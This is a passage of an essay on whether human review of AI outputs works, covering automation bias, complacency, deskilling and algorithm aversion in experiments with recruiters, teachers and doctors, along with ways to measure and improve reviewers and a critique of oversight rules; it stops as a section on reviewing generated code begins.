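In a 1999 study of automated advice, Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students in a simulated cockpit an imperfect computer aid and others only the ordinary gauges. Students with the aid were more likely to miss events that it failed to announce, and some followed its wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the team's conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence.

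Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two lines of research together in 2010, treating complacency and bias as overlapping results of attention directed away from the evidence. This explains why the two are hard to separate in practice. If a doctor approves a wrong diagnosis, the record does not show whether she failed to open the scan or opened it and deferred to the software.

### How reviewers come to miss errors

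Busy reviewers give their attention to whatever seems to need it most. This is often sensible, because rechecking a system that is right 99 times in 100 leaves less time for tasks that aren't automated. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, people with heavy workloads often consciously decide to rely on automation they know is imperfect. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

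Relying on a system's confidence to decide how carefully to check its output goes wrong when the case is unusual. A diagnostic tool may give a confident reading for a patient unlike anyone in its training data. The clinician has learned to spend little time on confident readings and sees nothing on the screen to indicate that this one needs more.

Rare errors are hard to spot even for someone with nothing else to do. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of failure. An operator who worked 2,000 hours a year for 40 years would have about a 1 in 125 chance of ever seeing such a system fail. AI systems that draft text fail far more often, but a reviewer who has approved 200 good letters in a row is still poorly prepared for an error in the next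 one.

Advice can also cause anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first answer one sees. A reviewer who is given a suggested deadline of 14 May, for example, may start from that date and look for a reason to reject it instead of working out the deadline from the rules. Polished writing may add to the effect. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes people less likely to put effort into an alternative explanation.

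*Black Box Warning* cites a medical example in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. The software therefore had a serious effect on treatment, even though clinicians did not accept most of its incorrect diagnoses.

Finally, reviewers can lose the skill they need to recognise errors. This happens more slowly than a lapse of attention, and it is more troublesome for an employer because a reviewer who has lost the skill would miss the error even when rested and given plenty of time.

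### Who takes part in the experiments

Many experiments on automation bias use people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online task marketplace to do jobs they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

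This weakens the claim that people defer to machines by nature and in every setting. Professional reviewers may still defer, because some approve hundreds of routine outputs a day and may care about each one as little as an online worker does. The experiments below differ in how closely they resemble such work.

### Checking an AI's figures

The largest of these studies, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), involved 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves so that they could control the mistakes.

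The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, while others only had to flag it. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

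The bonus and the early suggestions made no meaningful difference, but people who had to type in a correct value flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence of automation bias. Yet Beck and colleagues also found that these participants wrongly flagged fewer *correct* figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, the researchers found no difference in accuracy.

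The arithmetic of checking explains how both results can be true. With an error rate e, a detection rate d and a share f of good outputs wrongly rejected, the share of outputs handled correctly is

e·d + (1 − e)·(1 − f)

The typing requirement lowered both d and f, so people missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections, and accuracy stayed roughly the same. These two kinds of mistake rarely matter equally to an employer. If a missed error costs $1,000 and a needless correction costs $10, an employer would lose money by adding a similar number of missed errors to avoid needless corrections.

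Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of the three conditions. About 1,230 participants had answered questions on AI a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues could not assign these attitudes at random, so another trait, such as a habit of reading carefully, might explain both the scepticism and the accuracy.

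Some of the mistakes probably had little to do with trust in AI. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A reviewer who doesn't understand the rules will miss such an error whoever made it. The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

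More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which is very unlike the conditions that produce complacency. The task also took only minutes. Someone who checks emissions figures every day for a year, when only one in a hundred is wrong, might behave quite differently.

### Correcting a harsh grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some teachers that another teacher had given the mark and others that an AI had. The teachers could see everything they needed to work out the right mark. The technology news site Silicon Canals reports that the sample was 1,339 working teachers across Greece and that, in one version of the exercise, work worth eight points had received five.

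The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark remained from the correct one. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger among teachers who believed an AI had given the mark than among those who believed a colleague had. When the original mark was too generous, teachers' beliefs about who had given it made no detectable difference.

This demonstrates automation bias more clearly than the emissions experiment, because the work and the mark were identical and only the label changed. Complacency is an unlikely explanation, since the teachers had no history with the system that could have made them stop paying attention. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as more capable and more responsible.

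According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. This partly matches the emissions experiment, where people under 35 accepted more wrong figures than older participants, and people who liked AI accepted more than sceptics. An organisation that lets its keenest AI users volunteer as reviewers may therefore get the people least inclined to disagree with the AI.

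The teachers were judging an example, and no pupil's grade depended on the result. A single exercise can't show what happens after a term of marking with the same software, when teachers might have discovered its faults or stopped looking for them. A 22% wider gap also doesn't mean that 22% of teachers failed to correct the mark.

### Recruiters and the better AI

If people pay less attention to reliable systems, a better AI could in theory lead to worse decisions. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out a mathematical model of how this might happen. A recruiter has to decide whether an applicant is good, and the probability before seeing any evidence is p. The AI gives the applicant a score s between 0 and 1. A number a, which is at least 1, describes how precise the scores are, and at a = 1 they contain no information. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an applicant with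 score s is good is

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can find the right answer for certain with effort C, measured on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. If P is below C or above 1 − C, the risk of being wrong is smaller than C, so the recruiter accepts the AI's verdict. A more precise AI moves P towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer applicants.

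The effect on errors can go either way. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half of them good, and C is 0.1. The model then gives these results:

| AI's accuracy alone | Applicants the recruiter checks | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 800 | 10 |
| 87.5% | 406 | 16 |
| 97% | 96 | 7 |

Moving from the first AI to the second halves the checking and adds six wrong decisions. The third AI makes so few mistakes that the recruiter's inattention hardly matters. Checking less is also reasonable for the recruiter in this model. If each check counts a tenth as much as a wrong decision, the weighted total of checks and errors falls from 90 to 56 and then to 16. The employer is worse off only if errors harm the firm more than they harm the recruiter, which is common enough when the recruiter is paid by the hour.

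To test the idea, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, an average of about $40 an hour, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received no AI help or advice from one of three systems, and their instructions stated how accurate it was. After excluding 19 people who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua analysed the last 32 assessments from each recruiter. The estimates are as follows:

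| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | How often they followed the AI | Time per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each applicant than those with the 85% system, though they did not open significantly more of the application. The effect on their decisions is much less certain than this effect on time. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

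Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with the good AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. The results don't support this, since accuracy was 74% with the good AI and 72% with no AI. He also points out that the instructions differed in more than the numbers. They described the good AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". These differences in wording might have affected how hard the recruiters worked.

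Collins draws a different lesson from the experiment and would take people out of simple prediction tasks altogether. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right 74% of the time, so they must have overruled good advice far more often than they corrected bad advice.

That criticism goes too far for most hiring, where employers have no test score that reveals the right answer and care about more than mathematics. But it does undermine the idea that the recruiters stopped paying attention. Those with the 85% system spent about as long on each applicant as recruiters with no AI, and rejected its advice about a quarter of the time. The experiment is closer to paid work than the other two, because the recruiters believed they were screening applicants for a client. But it lasted only an hour, and neither imperfect system was reliable enough to show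 how people respond to an AI that errs once in a hundred cases.

### Losing skill

Some medical evidence now supports Bainbridge's worry that operators lose their skills, though the evidence is mixed. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

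Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without its help. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The result has become a standard warning about skill loss, but skill loss may not fully explain it. Poland suspended its national screening programme during the second period, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and their caseload rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate, though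 that difference could be chance. If the doctors' only problem had been working without the AI, one would expect them to find adenomas with it at least as often as before.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years, and the researchers argue that the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain the fall. They suspect that doctors who were used to the AI became less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. That would be a change in effort, closer to complacency than to forgotten skill, and it might be quicker to reverse.

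A longer study found no such decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises the study, in which 53 endoscopists performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. When working without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal".

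The study is reassuring about the steep fall seen in Poland, but less reassuring about learning. The weaker doctors' unaided performance did not improve in three years, and the study can't show whether it would have improved if they had never used AI. No one in either study worked with AI all the time. Doctors who regularly perform procedures unaided get practice that a clerk who only approves AI drafts does not, so both studies may understate what happens when unaided work disappears entirely.

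### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Victor Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" when people reject an algorithm's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. Automation bias lowers d in the arithmetic of checking, and algorithm aversion raises f.

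The term "algorithm aversion" became popular through Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found in 2015 that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans. In the emissions experiment, however, three wrong suggestions at the start did not make participants noticeably more suspicious. A likely reason is that nobody told them the suggestions were wrong, so anyone who missed the errors had no reason to lose trust in the AI.

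Recruiters who used Dell'Acqua's perfect system knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, and in the practice rounds they had seen whether their own decisions were correct. They still overruled it in about 15% of cases and were wrong every time. Experienced recruiters gained less from the system than inexperienced ones did.

In Dell'Acqua's model, aversion to the AI can only help, because a recruiter who underestimates the AI checks more applicants and every check reveals the truth. Real checks are less reliable, because the recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own. Replacing the advice of an 85% accurate system with their own opinion would usually lead to worse decisions. Overruling an AI helps only when the reviewer has better evidence about the case, for example when a manager knows why an employee was absent.

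In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, additional information about the patient, or both. The patient information improved their performance, but the AI predictions made no difference on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's view and their own as independent. If both views rest on the same shadow in the same image, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent views.

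The type of failure depends on what the reviewer has seen of the system and how well they can judge the case without it. A long run of good results encourages complacency, especially in someone with other work to do. Deference is more likely when the task is difficult, disagreeing takes extra effort, or the system appears competent, as the harsh grader did to the Greek teachers. Aversion tends to follow a visible mistake, and it also affects specialists who trust their own reading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that automation bias appears to vary with the interface and with whether people have to answer for their decisions, both of which an employer can change.

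The same reviewer may trust an AI system too little at first and too much later. After the system sends a customer an embarrassing letter, staff might spend a month rewriting good drafts. If they find no further mistakes, they are likely to return to approving drafts at a glance, although the system's error rate has not changed.

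## What makes human review work

Human review is effective if decisions are better with the reviewer than without, which can be checked by comparing the results. A reviewer who trusts an AI too much one month and too little the next may still do more good than harm. Catching errors isn't enough, because reviewers can also introduce them. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 letters and 20 are wrong. If the reviewer corrects 10 of these but introduces errors into 15 good letters, the organisation sends out 25 wrong letters, five more than without review.

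*Keeping an Eye on AI* also judges oversight by its results, namely whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system do better together than either would alone.

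Review can be effective without synergy. Suppose software makes the right decision in 70% of cases, a caseworker working alone does so in 90%, and the two together do so in 85%. Adding the caseworker raises accuracy by 15 percentage points over the software alone. Dropping the software would raise it by another 5 points, but would probably take more of the caseworker's time.

### Four conditions and a tired reviewer

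In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

A benefits officer who has been approving drafted decisions since nine in the morning might, at half past four, have 60 left to clear in 90 minutes, which allows 90 seconds for each.

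Her screen has a "reject" button, so she seems to have the power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which look like choices but make no difference, such as a broken stop button. If every case she rejects goes back through the same software and returns with the same answer, her button is a pseudo-option. If rejecting a case means staying late, she still has a real, though unattractive, choice. Lack of power may also affect how people see the rest of the job. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

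The officer has 90 seconds for each case. If it takes two minutes to open and read a claimant's file, she can't check the draft against it, however well she knows the rules. She needs only enough knowledge to recognise a wrong decision and know what to do about it, but at this pace she doesn't have even that.

Self-control includes being able to keep one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. They count such oversight as ineffective even if the person is conscientious. By the same reasoning, the officer's employer can't solve the problem by telling her to concentrate.

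A reviewer probably wants to get each case right, but she also wants to meet her target. A second role can conflict with reviewing, as when a personnel manager has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. Pay can also discourage careful review. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, says that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI.

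The officer has the authority and training to do her job, but she lacks the time and attention it requires. The four conditions explain such failures well but are less useful for predicting them, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" in a given setting. After any missed error, one can say the reviewer must have known too little. Someone still has to measure the results to find out whether a particular reviewer is effective.

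### What the experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a human-in-the-loop rule requires.

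The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and quality ratings, so the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' g, which expresses it in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. A negative number means the person and the AI did worse together.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Which results | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
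|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two alone | Deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two alone | Creating tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two alone | AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two alone | Person better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

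People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two working alone.

The last two rows matter most for a rule that requires review. When the AI was stronger than the person, giving the person the final say led to worse results than the AI got alone. When the person was stronger, the two together did better than either alone.

One set of experiments kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly, and 69% with the AI's help, so letting them decide would have led to 40 more errors per 1,000 cases than using the AI alone. With birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, which would have meant 170 fewer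 errors per 1,000 cases than using the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

The split between deciding and creating is less certain. In deciding tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creating tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the estimated gain for creating tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero. Even a well-established gain would be weak evidence about review, because writing a report with an AI's help is a different job from approving a finished draft.

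Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks go better because the AI can fill in the routine parts while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer and the person then chose. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their results were slightly positive on average, but that could easily be due to chance.

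The experiments behind these averages differed widely, and most used tasks chosen to suit a laboratory. The averages also reflect only the outcomes the researchers measured. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she prevents the one error in 10,000 that would kill a patient.

Later evidence mostly confirms the overall result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the losses were disappearing. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found them again in experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people and AI together did worse than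 the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some individual figures may be wrong, but the main results closely resemble those of the earlier, hand-compiled analysis.

The 2026 update also suggests why results differed between deciding and creating tasks. AI alone did much better than people alone at deciding, but only about as well at creating. The losses in deciding tasks may therefore come more from people overruling a stronger AI than from anything special about decisions. If so, better AI will make review harmful in more tasks, except where the reviewer has evidence that the system lacks. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the work, but the researchers say they can't tell whether dividing the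 work caused this.

### Changing how reviewers judge

Requiring reviewers to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's can keep the AI's answer from swaying them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is sceptical of most remedies but considers this one promising, and cites two experiments in which prompting people to answer first improved results.

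A reviewer can help catch an AI's errors even when the reviewer is less accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a reviewer working alone gets 20% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will disagree in 26% of cases, and the reviewer can look at those again. The AI's errors go unnoticed only when both are wrong, which happens in 2% of cases. That figure will be higher if the same misleading document leads both to the wrong answer.

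Reviewers who judge each case before seeing the AI's output have to do the whole job themselves, which removes most of the reason for buying the software. An employer could require this for a random sample instead. The method also suits decisions better than drafts. A reviewer won't write a whole letter just to check a draft, but can look up the deadline in the rules before reading the one in the draft.

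An easier option is to force a pause before the reviewer can approve anything. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for a while partly counteracted the influence of the AI's answer, though people also liked the system less. A 30-second pause on each of 200 cases a day takes 100 minutes. It gives the benefits officer time to open the file but doesn't ensure that she does.

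Warnings take almost no effort to provide. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, in which participants examined tissue images to decide whether a patient had an invented disease. The rule was simple (for example, a majority of dark cells meant disease), and people could apply it well without help. Participants first classified 60 images with advice from an AI that consistently made the same kind of mistake, then 25 more without the AI.

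In the first experiment, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These mean the same thing, but people who read the error rate followed less of the bad advice and were less likely to keep making the AI's mistake after the advice stopped. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also made people less likely to adopt the mistake.

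The third experiment added a group that worked without AI from the start. People who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it. In this task, switching off the AI would have been better. The participants were judging an imaginary disease, so the size of the benefit may be different for doctors. The persistence of the AI's mistake is also a problem for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's output, because a reviewer who has absorbed a system's bias will bring it to her own answer.

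Explanations have a mixed record. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence levels from the AI made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, perhaps because generative AI gives better ones or because the experiments differed in other ways. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

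Some of this variation may depend on what an explanation contains. An explanation such as "The claimant missed the deadline" is only another AI output, and fluent wording may discourage the reviewer from checking it. "The claim form has a stamp of 3 June on page 2" points her to evidence she can verify in seconds.

### Changing the job

The consultant Leigh Coney recommends occasionally inserting errors into AI outputs and recording whether reviewers notice. American Banker reports that he would share the results with the whole team anonymously, so that nobody feels singled out.

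An organisation can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting a known number of errors. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, the rate is about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. If they also caught 14 real errors in the same month, there were probably about 20 in total, so they probably missed about six.

Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. A manager who plants only swapped digits will overestimate how well reviewers catch errors. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the work goes out.

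Coney would also rotate reviews among teams, appoint a different "AI skeptic" each week, and occasionally bring in outside experts, who haven't had time to become complacent. The article reports no trials of these suggestions. A newcomer may look more carefully but know less about the rules, so rotation probably works best between people who already understand the subject.

Giving reviewers fewer cases would help the benefits officer more directly. In one method, the software produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one in, say, 95% of cases. If the set contains only one answer, the decision goes through automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this made people more accurate on certain tasks. The drawback is that nobody reviews the cases where the only answer in the set is wrong.

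Review can be tedious even when there isn't much of it. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found this manageable but disliked the repetition, and they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference.

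The researchers then changed the software so that tutors could filter the conversations and share their findings with each other. Tutors liked both features but still doubted that their work mattered. Their doubts had some basis, since the team used their comments to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for reviewers seeing no effect from their work. Their study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, but it suggests that employers should tell reviewers what happened to the errors they reported.

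Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the AI without suffering for it. Sterz and colleagues suspect that a duty to file a report after every override will lead people to approve outputs when they have doubts they can't easily explain. Green worries that people often override good advice, and thinks it is worth testing a rule that overrides require written reasons and a supervisor's approval. An employer could address both concerns by asking for reasons for a random sample of both approvals and overrides, so that disagreeing takes no more paperwork than agreeing.

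Organizations should protect reviewers' ability to override outputs without aiming for more overrides. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why they do it and how long they take, but warns that a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good. Suppose two reviewers each change 100 of 1,000 outputs, 50 of which were wrong. One corrects 40 errors and alters 60 good outputs, while the other corrects five errors and alters 95 good outputs. Both have the same override rate, so someone has to recheck the cases to find out which reviewer is correcting more errors.

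### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He thinks all three approaches share the same flaw. His argument runs as follows:

1. People cannot reliably do the oversight that these policies ask of them.
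2. Requiring it therefore makes flawed systems look safe and shifts blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.
3. Institutions should instead have to justify a system, and show that any human oversight works, before they use it.

Green supports the claim that people can't do the job by citing studies of automation bias and examples from government practice. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often disagreed with algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and this tended to keep more people in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

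Green also sees Bainbridge's irony in these policies, since they rely on staff to find the mistakes of an algorithm that predicts better than they do. The 2024 analysis supports him, since people made results worse when the AI was better than they were. But it also found clear gains when people were better than the AI, and Green mentions a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

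His claim is most convincing for predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because nobody can look up the answer when the judge has to decide. It is much weaker for outputs that a person can verify. A lawyer can discover that a case is missing from a database without being better than an AI at legal research.

Green uses *State v. Loomis* to show how oversight makes a flawed system acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, but the judges' discretion reassured it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it can't change a sentence, and raises all the court's original worries if it can.

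Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion". After a false facial recognition match led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the technology suppliers blamed the investigation rather than the system.

These cases illustrate the danger but don't establish how common it is. Showing that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad systems would require knowing what the agencies would have done without the rules. Some might have bought the same software and used it without human review.

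Wilson and colleagues similarly accuse companies and commentators of "humanwashing", a term modelled on "greenwashing". To test a claim that a human is in the loop, they suggest asking whether the person takes part in training the system or in its decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. If the person is involved in the decisions but has no evident effect, they regard the claim as probable humanwashing.

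Many honest employers would fail this test because they have never measured their reviewers' work. The term "humanwashing" suggests an intention to mislead, which a lack of evidence doesn't prove. These are still good questions for a customer to ask, because having a reviewer is no reason to feel safe if nobody has measured the reviewer's work.

Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing. It would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be wrong even if the software and its overseers never made a mistake. The agency would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the agency rely mostly on the algorithm, with light supervision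 at most.

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would test the two together beforehand, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

### Measuring review before relying on it

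One can accept much of Green's evidence and still think that he gives up on review too soon. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and rarely spoils a good output is unreliable but still improves decisions. If her employer knows how many errors she catches, it can try to raise that rate by planting errors for her to find or shortening her queue, and it can avoid relying on her to catch more than she does.

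Some recent frameworks take this approach. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes that drug developers assess a system's risk before giving any credit for human review, and then test the review as part of the workflow. Assessing risk first partly answers Green's worry about false security, because a company can't call a system low-risk just by adding a reviewer.

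Regulators may accept weaker evidence that oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. The experiments provide better evidence but require a lot of expertise. The benefits officer would pass a checklist test because she has a reject button and has completed her training.

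Green also wants evidence from tests, but the two sides disagree about what to do when there is none. Green would assume that oversight fails, and keep the system out of use, until an agency proves otherwise. Someone with more faith in improvement would let the agency start with imperfect review and strengthen it as results come in. That approach is easier to defend for letters that staff can correct later than for decisions that send people to jail.

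An agency could settle part of the dispute by randomly assigning cases to the software alone, to staff alone, or to the software with a reviewer, and having specialists establish the right answers afterwards. The experiment would need to run for months with ordinary workloads, so that complacency has time to develop. To distinguish reliably between detection rates of 40% and 60%, it would also need about 100 wrong outputs for each group of reviewers. If 1% of outputs are wrong, that means 10,000 cases per group, which is another reason to plant errors.

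If reviewers improved decisions under those conditions, Green's first claim would be too broad. His claim about legitimacy needs different evidence, such as whether agencies subject to oversight rules adopt worse systems than other agencies. It would also help to know what agencies do with bad results, such as a finding that reviewers catch only one error in five. Measuring review has served its purpose if the agency then improves the review or withdraws the system, but Green's objection still holds if the agency keeps the system and continues to describe the reviewers as a safeguard.

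## Reviewing generated code

Software teams required human review long before they used AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. A developer works on a separate copy of the code and submits the finished change as a "pull request". In code review, colleagues inspect the change, ask for modifications and eventually merge it into the shared version. The team later packages merged changes into a release, the numbered version that people install. Review keeps a person in the loop because a change stays out of the product until someone approves it. Approving an AI agent's actions on a computer while it writes the code is a separate duty.

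Reviewers look for faults, but they also learn how the new code works, so someone can repair it if the author has left by the time it breaks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that treats review as a way of sharing knowledge as well as catching defects. Review also records who submitted a change and who approved it, which establishes who is accountable for it. With generated code, the reviewer may be the first person to read the change closely, because the developer who submitted it may only have described what it should do.

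### More changes than people can read

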